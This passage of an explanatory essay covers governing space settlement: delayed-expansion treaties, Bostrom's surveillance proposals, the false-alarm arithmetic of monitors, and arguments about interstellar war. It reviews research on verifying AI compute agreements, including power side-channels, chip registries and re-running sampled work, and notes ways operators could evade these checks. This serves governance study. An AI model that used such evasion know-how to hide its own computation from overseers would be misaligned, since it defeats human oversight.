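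The essay also considers rules that would take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the Earth's. Governments could accept such rules more easily now, but they might have little time once the rules applied. If a space economy grew eightyfold in four years, as Stone expects a leader's solar collectors to do, it would go from 1 to 80 per cent of the Earth's present economy. Negotiators took nine years to agree on the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. The details and the means of inspection would therefore have to be ready before the trigger.

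### Waiting until after a long reflection

Some philosophers, including Ord and William MacAskill, would put off the decision about settlement until people understand better what they want from it. They propose a "long reflection", a period lasting perhaps centuries or more in which a civilisation that had made itself safe would try to work out its values before doing anything irreversible. Stone offers Antarctica as an example of how plans can change. Governments once expected to mine it and divide it up, but they froze the territorial claims in 1959 and agreed to ban mining in 1991. The precedent is encouraging, but governments gave up little because mining under the ice would have lost money anyway. Self-replicating machines, by contrast, could make the resources of space very profitable.

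Each year of delay shrinks the volume of space that anyone could still reach by about one part in 5.5 billion. Standard cosmology puts the edge of this region about 16.5 billion light-years away. A signal that leaves a year late stays about a light-year behind, so this distance shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so it shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year. The region that slower probes can reach is smaller but shrinks at a similar rate.

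| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost, in Milky Ways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 2 |
| 100 years | 1 in 55 million | 180 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 550,000 | 18,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,500 | 1.8 million |
| 55 million years | 1% | 100 million |

A civilisation that waits loses two galaxies a year, which is a tiny share of what remains. Stars also burn fuel in the meantime. The Sun has about five billion years left, so it uses up roughly one part in five billion of its remaining fuel each year. That would double the yearly loss if other stars were similar, but most are smaller and last much longer. For someone who values the future in proportion to its resources, waiting 10,000 years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about four in a million.

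The risk of extinction while waiting could matter far more. Ord estimates natural existential risk alone at one in ten thousand per century, about 5,500 times the share of the universe lost in that time. This would be a strong reason not to wait if interstellar settlement were the only protection, but a ban on interstellar travel would still allow people to live in many places around the Sun. Ord's model of planetary backups suggests that a handful of settlements can remove most local risk if they fail independently. A civilisation could also settle a few nearby stars and then stop.

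Deciding when the reflection is over is harder. The commenter who wanted AI to solve moral philosophy before the treaty was in effect proposing a very short reflection. That might work if AI can do philosophy and people trust the results, but some people may not want to reflect at all. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter expected religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and thought the practice would spread as people competed to prove their loyalty. Another replied that few groups would keep their beliefs fixed for more than a few centuries, and that a rule could forbid people from making permanent commitments without knowing what they were giving up.

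Even sincere reflection might produce conclusions that people today would reject. A participant in the same discussion reported a common objection to having AI act on what people would want after much more thought. The objection is that someone who has thought for a thousand years may be too alien for anyone today to accept that person's wishes as their own. It also applies to a long reflection, although people living through one would change gradually and could object along the way.

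A staged release of space resources would allow some settlement while delaying the rest. According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project raises the idea of allocating 10 per cent of space resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. The essay itself proposes releasing everything within 1,000 light-years first, then further shells of the same thickness one at a time, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds. The first shell would hold roughly ten million stars, less than a ten-thousandth of those in the Milky Way. But settlers at its edge would be much closer to the next shell than anyone on Earth, and could be tempted to take it before the next round began.

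### Expanding without new actors

N counts actors, so a civilisation could spread without raising N if nobody independent lived in the new places. Stone suggests sending machines without people to other stars to harvest energy for later projects, or to run computations that produce pure happiness. Copying errors could still turn a harvester into something else, and any machine able to run a star system for a billion years might need enough intelligence to count as an actor itself.

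Outposts also conflict with a cap on holdings. If machines around a thousand stars all served one government at home, N would stay at one, but that government would control a thousand stars. It would have more power to cause a catastrophe than any of a thousand separate settlements, and there would be nobody to correct it.

Stone also suggests letting people flourish in virtual worlds run by machines, with no way to affect anything outside. This depends on digital minds being able to feel, which Pearce denies and Stone accepts. The machines would need very strict limits, since they would control all the physical resources. They would also have to keep the worlds sealed, which would be hard. In 2014, computer scientists showed that a program could repeatedly read one part of memory to change nearby data it had no permission to access, an effect called Rowhammer. A world full of clever people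 would have billions of years to look for similar flaws. Sealing a world also would not protect its inhabitants from one another, so the bans on torture and slavery would have to apply inside.

Another possibility is to let settlements become actors but move them so far apart that they can never affect each other. The expansion of space already separates distant galaxies in this way, but gravity holds the Milky Way together, so its stars will not drift apart. Accelerating a star like the Sun to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take several thousand times the energy it emits in its lifetime. Sending settlers to distant galaxies would take much less energy.

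Settlements would still have to wait for cosmic expansion to isolate them from each other. On standard cosmology, two settlements 10 billion light-years apart today could affect each other for roughly another 9 billion years. At 1 billion light-years apart, they could do so for nearly 50 billion years, and at 100 million light-years, for nearly 90 billion. Until then, a catastrophe in one could reach the other. Separation would mainly protect settlements that started very far apart, and the number of actors could still grow within each isolated region.

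Limits on human expansion would not bind aliens. Stone argues that if other civilisations exist, a small and cautious humanity could lose any say in how they govern the galaxy, which is a reason to expand sooner. But this is a weak reason to drop every limit, because more human settlements would also mean more chances of a human catastrophe.

### Why a delay needs enforcement

A delay fails if a single actor breaks it. Suppose 200 states can each launch a self-replicating probe, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of doing so against the rules. Over a thousand years, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. The same arithmetic makes a large ungoverned galaxy dangerous, but the motive here is stronger, because far more people might want to own a galaxy than to destroy one. A state that expected others to cheat would also have a reason to launch first, even if it preferred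 to wait.

*How to make the future better* suggests that countries might solve a similar problem on Earth through repeated cooperation. The United States and China could each pledge to limit the new power generation they build each year, and each could respond if the other cheated. This works because one extra power station does not decide the contest. A probe launch leaves much less opportunity to respond. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a Dyson swarm could finish its launches within hours, and nobody could call the probes back.

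Agreements on Earth have rarely had to last as long as a long reflection might. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* delays superintelligence by only ten years, partly on the expectation that a longer pause would collapse or give cheats time to catch up.

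Fast launches are hard to hide and slow ones can be overtaken, which gives the enforcers of a delay some help. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that launching one probe at 80 per cent of the speed of light takes about 9 × 10^20 joules, or nearly a year and a half of humanity's present energy use. A one-ton probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need only about four minutes of that energy use, so a small group might launch it unnoticed. But it would take 420 years to reach the nearest star, and a faster probe could leave four centuries later and still arrive first, if its senders knew the slow probe's destination.

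This protection disappears as holdings grow. A controller with a billionth of the Sun's output could supply the energy for the faster launch in about 40 minutes. Anyone who wants to delay settlement would therefore have to limit or inspect large power supplies and launchers long before anything left the solar system.

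## Detecting forbidden activity

Inspectors who watched large power supplies and launchers could detect early on that somebody was preparing to leave the solar system. Enforcing a ban on torture or dangerous physics experiments would need much closer surveillance, because inspectors would have to know what was happening inside laboratories and computers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) explains why even a civilisation on one planet might need surveillance that close.

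### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck rather than care, and points out that nobody can uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. A few people would have used the bomb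 out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, destroying one city after another.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

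- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

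| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use their destructive power | Whichever country launches its nuclear weapons first survives |
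| 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global warming is several times worse than it really is |

### Why Bostrom wants both policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals and governing states. He rejects halting all invention because that would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up defences is worthwhile, but if no good defence exists, it only delays the danger.

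If mass destruction were easy, changing people's motives would do little to prevent it. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then help only if the number needed fell between the new total and the old one, and the chance of that is about one in twenty.

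That leaves policing and governance, and neither is enough alone. A state that watched its citizens perfectly could stop a home-made bomb but might still start a nuclear war. A world authority could prevent the war, but it could not stop the bomb-maker without close policing. If one person could make a virus that killed billions, both would be needed, because every state would have to watch its own population and somebody would have to compel any state that refused on privacy grounds. Bostrom therefore concludes that a general safeguard needs extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

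The same reasoning applies to a settled galaxy, where each star system would have to police its inhabitants and something would have to ensure that every system did. But surveillance offers little protection against honest mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. An inspector who shared that assumption would have approved the test. A monitor looking for attempts to trigger vacuum decay would likewise miss any method nobody had thought of.

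### The wearable monitor

To show what close policing might involve, Bostrom describes a device with a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", which everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. In another version, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous recording, and it goes to the authorities if at least ten think it deserves investigation.

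He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. This is a rough test of affordability, and he does not estimate the system's actual cost. At $140 per person, covering today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year.

The number of officials needed would depend heavily on how often the software raised an alert. If it flagged each person once a month and an official spent five minutes on each case, the system would need about 4.6 million full-time officials. If it flagged each person once a day, the system would need nearly 140 million, and paying them $20,000 a year each would cost more than twice Bostrom's whole budget.

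Bostrom warns that the system could help a despot stay in power, and his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against such powers. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want them, which people should weigh against the other arguments.

He argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. A blogger might publish a simple recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving only hours or days to respond, and a surveillance system would take years to build. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a later government could switch it on for its own purposes.

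### What an outsider can see

A civilisation spread over many stars would first have to look for forbidden activity from a distance. The easiest sign to see is waste heat, which a machine in space can lose only by radiating it or throwing hot material away. If a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun absorbed all the sunlight and radiated the energy outwards, its temperature would be about 120°C. A distant astronomer would see the star fade in visible light and shine strongly in the infrared.

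Smaller installations could escape notice. A computer using a billionth of the Sun's output, enough to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, would give off about three times as much heat as the Earth. The dust between the planets gives off about a hundred times as much heat as the computer would, so the computer would be very hard to detect from another star.

An observer inside the same star system could see much more, including mines, factories, radiators and launchers. Forethought expects the nightwatchman, its proposed local enforcer, to watch industrial growth, outgoing probes and the creation of new superintelligences. The nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in the system. It would also have to audit how the inhabitants used their computers, and it could not learn enough about that by looking at the computers from the outside.

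A computer's heat output limits how much ordinary computing it can be doing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a computer that gives off one watt can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second. The limit is the same whether the computer is running a weather forecast, a happy mind or a tormented one. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do more computing with less heat, which would make the limit less useful.

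Forethought illustrates the problem with two traders. Earl lives on Earth and wants more copies of himself to exist. Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants more "hedonium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. They agree that Earl will run hedonium and Andy will run copies of Earl. Computers running either one would probably look about the same from space, so Earl cannot easily tell whether Andy is running the promised copies or just more hedonium.

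Suppose Earl somehow learns that Andy has cheated. The news takes over two million years to reach Earl, who has kept his side of the bargain all that time. He can stop then, but Andy has already received most of what he wanted, and Andy's other possible partners may take even longer to hear about the cheating. Forethought proposes letting the traders ask a nightwatchman at each end to check and enforce the contract.

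### Finding today's computers

People are already working on a smaller version of this problem, because agreements to limit dangerous AI would require countries to check one another's computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides the job into checking that declared work is what the operator claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. Earl mostly needs the first check, since he wants to know that his copies are running. Anyone enforcing a ban on torture also needs the second, because a controller could run the minds it had declared and torment others elsewhere.

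Undeclared work might take place in a hidden data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes these sites from other large buildings. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

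Proposed rules would cover sites too small for satellites to find reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. It would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which would take 16 H100s about five years at typical efficiency. Those chips would use about 16 kilowatts, a six-hundredth of the smallest power draw that satellites can reliably find.

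Governments could instead track chips from the factory. A registry would record each chip's location and owner until the chip was destroyed, and inspectors would check a random sample. The industry is concentrated enough to make this plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the specialised memory. The registry is still a proposal, and it would have to account for the millions of chips already sold.

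Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden computers will be the first part of verification to fail. A registry would work for longer while chip factories remain few and large. But self-replicating machines in space could make their own chips, so there would be no small group of suppliers to watch. A registry would then have to cover every machine that makes chips, starting with the first.

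### Finding out what the computers are doing

Inspectors can visit a data centre once they know where it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable" and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with cameras, satellite images, environmental samples and accounts of nuclear material. Visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot see what happens between visits. The strictest proposed audits would add destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but these are not yet feasible.

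A chip's power use can reveal what broad kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained AI models, ran finished models or did other work. Their software told the three apart with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The method works because training, unlike running a finished model, updates the model after each round of calculation, and the update leaves a distinctive pattern in the current.

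This experiment shows that the method works on one chip in a laboratory. Using it in a real data centre would require physical access to the hardware and probably inspectors on site all the time. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also come from a single H200. They include cases of training hidden inside work that was supposed to be running finished models.

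Chips that train an AI model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a single meter for the whole building, outside the operator's control, could detect this rhythm, and that hiding it would be expensive. These results come from a model of a data centre, and inspectors have not yet shown that the method works in a real one.

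Chips also have their own sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to recognise AI training from these readings, and it did so reliably when the operator was not trying to deceive it. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp used an external sensor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) offers another partial solution: timing how quickly a chip responds to small test tasks, which can indicate how busy it is without relying on trusted software built into the chip.

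Security features inside chips could reveal more. Some chips already have "secure boot", which is meant to stop them from running unapproved system software. Baker and colleagues describe how such a chip could also sign a certificate stating which program it ran on which data. Developers have built a limited version of this. However, researchers have repeatedly broken security features of this kind, and in 2024 alone Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in related technologies from Intel and AMD. A hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so fixing it could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

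A separate device could instead watch the data entering and leaving a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all this traffic and the time. A hash is a short code calculated from data that would almost certainly change if the data did. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches the recorded hashes. Watching the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say this would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

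States can also get evidence from people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage. These methods already exist, so states could use them sooner than most of the technical ones. They work best when a violation needs many accomplices, any of whom might talk. They would work less well against a controller whose workers were all obedient AI systems, because none of those workers would inform on it.

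### Re-running samples of work

An inspector can also check declared work by repeating part of it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which operators record their work, and a data centre trusted by both sides that reruns parts of it. If the results match closely enough, the inspector has evidence that the operator did the declared work. The inspector also checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all the time the chips were available.

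If a share f of the declared work is false and the inspector repeats n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The number of pieces needed for a 95 per cent chance of success is about 3/f when f is small.

| Share of declared work that is false | Pieces to repeat for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
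| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Sampling works well against an operator that lies about a large part of its work, as one secretly training a very large model would have to. Baker and colleagues warn that operators might report results they never computed, and there are no reliable tests for this yet. They also conclude that the sensor-based checks suit cases where missing a small fraction of the work does little harm.

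Even if an inspector could account for 99 per cent of the Sun's output, the missing 1 per cent would be ten million times the amount needed to cause astronomical suffering. That amount is a billionth of the Sun's output, and detection methods would have to improve enormously before they could rule out the misuse of such a small share.

Earl could check some of Andy's work by re-running it. Andy would send a hash of each day's work, Earl would choose some days at random, and Andy would then send the full records of those days for Earl to repeat. If Andy had run something else on those days, the results would not match. But one request and reply would take about five million years, and even a perfect match would not tell Earl what Andy's other computers were doing.

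Most of these methods are at an early stage. Inspectors and satellites are available now, and researchers have tested power sensors on single chips. Reliable certificates from chips, complete records of their traffic, and large-scale re-running of computations between rival states need more work. Nobody has tested whether any method can detect whether a computer is causing suffering, because nobody knows what to look for.

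### Revealing only whether someone broke a rule

Inspections could expose trade secrets, military plans and private lives. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" to limit this. Information goes only to those who need it for an approved purpose, and several independent parties must consent before the system operates. In the strictest form, an inspector learns only whether someone broke a rule.

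In such a check, the operator and the inspector could first agree on a program and examine its code. The operator would then supply encrypted data that only that program can read. Protected hardware would run the program without showing the inspector the data, then produce a signed answer of "pass" or "fail".

The amount of information that escapes can be tiny. A large AI model might have a trillion numerical settings of 16 bits each. If an inspector received one yes-or-no answer a day, copying the model that way would take 44 billion years. But a single answer can do great harm if it reveals whether a particular person opposes the government, so the safeguard also depends on who approves the questions.

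Requiring several parties to consent to an inspection protects against abuse, but it also makes legitimate inspections easier to block. Suppose an inspection needs five approvals, and each party independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is only 1 in 100,000, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt and could withhold approval.

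The method has had some practical use. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used protected hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. These partners were willing, and checks would be much harder between enemies, one of whom may have built the hardware.

Forethought would probably oppose its own nightwatchman proposal if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the short universal code. It also suggests matching the level of surveillance to the danger. Checks for tax evasion could be lax, because a few people avoiding galactic taxes would do limited harm, but checks for vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough.

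Jacob Watts, whom Stone quotes in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, imagines monitors with even less power, which could only raise an alarm and leave others to decide what to do. They would be spread throughout a civilisation, watch for dangerous projects such as an attempt to trigger vacuum decay, and immediately delete all irrelevant information. Stone thinks this would be practical with highly sophisticated technology and could expose a project long before anyone started building the equipment for it.

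Deleting recordings would protect people's privacy and leave a future tyrant with no archive to search. But it would make the monitors harder to check, because nobody could look back to see what they had missed. A settler facing a false accusation might want recordings that the monitor had deleted.

### False alarms

Even very reliable monitors would raise many false alarms in a galaxy. Suppose there are 10^11 settled systems, and the monitors raise one false alarm per million systems per century. The total is

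10^11 × 10^−6 = 100,000 false alarms per century

or almost three a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many real attempts there are. The table assumes that the monitors catch all of them.

| Chance of a real attempt, per system per century | Real attempts per century | False alarms per real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 1,000 |
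| 1 in a trillion | 0.1 | 1 million |

Bostrom thinks that if bombs destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the table, that ratio corresponds to one real attempt per 100 million systems per century. If there were only one attempt per trillion systems, there would be about a million false alarms for every correct one.

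Making the monitors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more real attempts through. The monitors could miss at most one attempt in ten million if they are to cut the risk per system per century from 10^−12 to the 10^−19 that so many systems need to last a billion years. Monitors that stopped 97 per cent of attempts would only postpone the likely date of the first catastrophe from about 700 years away to about 23,000.

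The response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Suppose one alarm in a million is real, and a real attempt would destroy all 100 billion systems. Ignoring an alarm would lead to the loss of 100,000 systems on average. A ruler who considered only this average, and could respond only by destroying the suspect system, would do so every time. After 100 million years, the ruler would have destroyed as many systems as the civilisation had settled.

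A tolerable scheme therefore needs milder responses. For disputes over AI on Earth, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating, demanding closer inspection, and temporarily stopping the computers if doubts remain. Pausing a physics experiment for a month would do very little harm compared with destroying a star system.

A second monitor could also check each alarm. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a thousand, false alarms would fall from 100,000 to 100 per century. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and two copies of the same design might both be wrong for the same reason. Requiring them to agree would also roughly double the number of missed attempts if both were equally likely to miss one. The second monitor would have to be close enough to finish its check before the suspect finished the experiment.

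## Enforcing rules across interstellar distances

A real alarm requires a response, but nobody can respond quickly from another star. A radio signal takes 4.2 years to travel between the Sun and the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. A fleet sent in response has to make the same journey more slowly. The table assumes that the fleet leaves as soon as the news arrives and flies at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

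| Distance to the crime | News arrives after | Fleet arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 4.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 20.4 light-years (the star Gliese 581) | 20.4 years | 46 years |
| 100,000 light-years (width of the Milky Way) | 100,000 years | 225,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 5.6 million years |

### Why punishment comes too late

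An aggressor could use the delay to prepare. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, machines could take a planet like Mercury apart in 31 years. A conqueror at a Sun-like star 20 light-years away could therefore start building after the attack and finish about 15 years before the fleet arrived. Before launch, the fleet's builders would have to guess how much the conqueror would grow in the roughly 46 years between the attack and the fleet's arrival.

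Enforcers acting on outdated information might also punish the wrong people. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. A fleet sent to punish a cruel government could arrive to find that its citizens had overthrown it decades earlier.

Punishment after the fact is useless against a catastrophe that spreads at nearly the speed of light. Suppose an experiment 100 light-years away creates a bubble of vacuum decay that expands at 99.9999 per cent of the speed of light. A warning sent the moment the bubble forms would arrive only 53 minutes before it. The bubble would already have killed whoever created it, and would soon kill anyone who could punish them. The threat of punishment might deter some people, but not those who are willing to die or who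 cause the disaster by mistake. Enforcers have to stop the experiment before it happens, so they have to be nearby.

### Torres's case against settlement

In the Nautilus essay *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres argues that distance would also make war very hard to avoid. Settlers would adapt to different environments and redesign their bodies and minds until they became separate species that could barely understand one another. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. With so little trust, each side would see the other's defences as preparation for an attack and arm itself in response. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

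On Earth, people escape this trap by setting up a government with a monopoly on force, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan would be too slow, and compares it to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery.

The alternative is deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate if attacked. This requires knowing who attacked, which would be hard with perhaps billions of species. The victim must also survive long enough to strike back, and Torres points out that defences have often lagged behind new weapons. A species that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

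Torres also set out the argument in a longer academic paper, concluding that every second of delay in settling space is immensely desirable. Bostrom had calculated how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay. Torres considers whether colonies could stay at peace without a world government, as some countries on Earth do. Democracies rarely fight each other, and neither do countries that gain a lot from trading together. Torres answers that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democracies or will trade.

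*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, breaks the paper's argument into numbered premises and argues that they show only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. The post suggests that isolation would make war less likely, because people fight over resources they share, and colonies 200 light-years apart share very little. This is a good reply to the worry about wars over resources, but a weaker one to the worry about wars started out of fear, since a frightened government might attack a neighbour that had nothing it wanted.

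### Deudney's case and a federal answer

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related argument about our own solar system in *Dark Skies* (2020), where he says that a species living on several planets would probably form an anarchy prone to total war. (In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above the states.) According to Law & Liberty's review, *Should We Boldly Go?*, Deudney expects space to be "extremely offense dominant", meaning that damaging others would be much easier than protecting oneself. He worries, among other things, that somebody could use asteroids as bombs. Any engine that can divert an asteroid from hitting Earth can also put one on a collision course.

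Signal delay matters little within the solar system. A message from Earth reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes and Neptune in about four hours. Deudney worries that destructive power would grow faster than the institutions that restrain it. Another review, also called *Dark Skies* (2023), says that he hopes to limit war through arms control and greater political unity, both of which would be harder if distant colonies drifted apart culturally.

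Deudney wants states to ban colonies on Mars and the asteroids and to leave asteroid deflection to an international body. Law & Liberty argues that other countries could easily monitor such a ban because space projects are so large, but questions what they would do if the United States or China broke it. They might well do nothing, since confronting a great power could start the war the ban is meant to prevent.

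In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) accepts that unregulated expansion would be dangerous, but argues that the danger comes from anarchy rather than from space. He notes that countries on Earth already live in anarchy and have nuclear weapons, so humanity needs stronger common institutions whether or not it leaves the planet. He proposes a world federation that would handle only the problems its members could not solve themselves, and would later extend to other planets. He argues that if people can make this work on Earth, they can make it work in space. Deudney argues instead that people who fail to overcome anarchy on Earth, where conditions are favourable, are even less likely to overcome it elsewhere.

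Crawford's federation could work across the solar system, where a message and its reply take hours at most. It would not work across the Milky Way, because a federal court at one edge would wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other.

### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. He argues that delays of minutes or hours are trivial, and that delays of years or decades are comparable to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people come to live much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more, he says, would have some of the effects Torres describes. Ćirković is right that a few neighbouring systems would be easier to govern than a galaxy. But ancient empires often lost their distant provinces, and a space colony, unlike a province, could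 turn a planet into solar collectors before forces sent to stop it arrived.

Ćirković also doubts that anyone could build a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart against their own gravity would take at least 6 × 10^50 joules, more than the energy from converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns. It would also take tens of millions of years, giving the victims plenty of time to prepare. This is a strong objection to brute-force weapons, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, which would spread by itself once started. Ćirković dismisses that danger as too improbable to worry about. That may be right for any one civilisation, but the small probabilities would add up across billions of them.

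His case against interstellar conquest is stronger. Defenders would know their own system, have supplies close by and could concentrate their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Attackers who wanted resources would do better to go to an unclaimed star. Even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars, two billion would remain unclaimed. Fanatics who wanted to spread an ideology could broadcast it using far fewer resources than they would need to send an army.

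Ćirković expects aggression to fade anyway, because natural selection produced it and advanced civilisations will no longer evolve that way. This is much less certain, because if settlers race for territory as Hanson describes, selection will continue in a new form and may favour aggression again.

### Offence and defence

Space is "defence dominant" if holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. In 2025 Stone expected the opposite, arguing that a country takes centuries to build but nuclear weapons could destroy it within an hour. Stone also could not imagine any defence against a self-replicating probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to beat them. Stone admitted that most people who had discussed the subject disagreed. By 2026 Stone thought that fundamental physics would probably favour defenders, but added that the size of their advantage matters.

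A fast attacker supplies the energy for its own destruction, which is one reason to expect defenders to win. If a probe flying at 99 per cent of the speed of light hit a one-gram grain of dust, the collision would release the energy of 130,000 tons of TNT, almost nine times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Stone suggests surrounding star systems with debris as a defence. Debris would not stop a laser beam, but scattered habitats that kept changing course would be hard to hit. An attacker could not be sure of destroying all of them in a first strike, and the survivors could retaliate. Defence dominance therefore also weakens Torres's case against deterrence, though the survivors would still have to work out who had attacked them.

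If defending a star system were much easier than conquering it, neighbours would have little reason to fear conquest, but a government that tortured its own inhabitants would be protected too. Suppose conquering a system takes 1,000 times the resources needed to defend it. An alliance of 1,000 systems could overthrow a cruel regime that held one system. But if the regime held one-thousandth of the galaxy, everyone else combined could not defeat it.

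### A central enforcer

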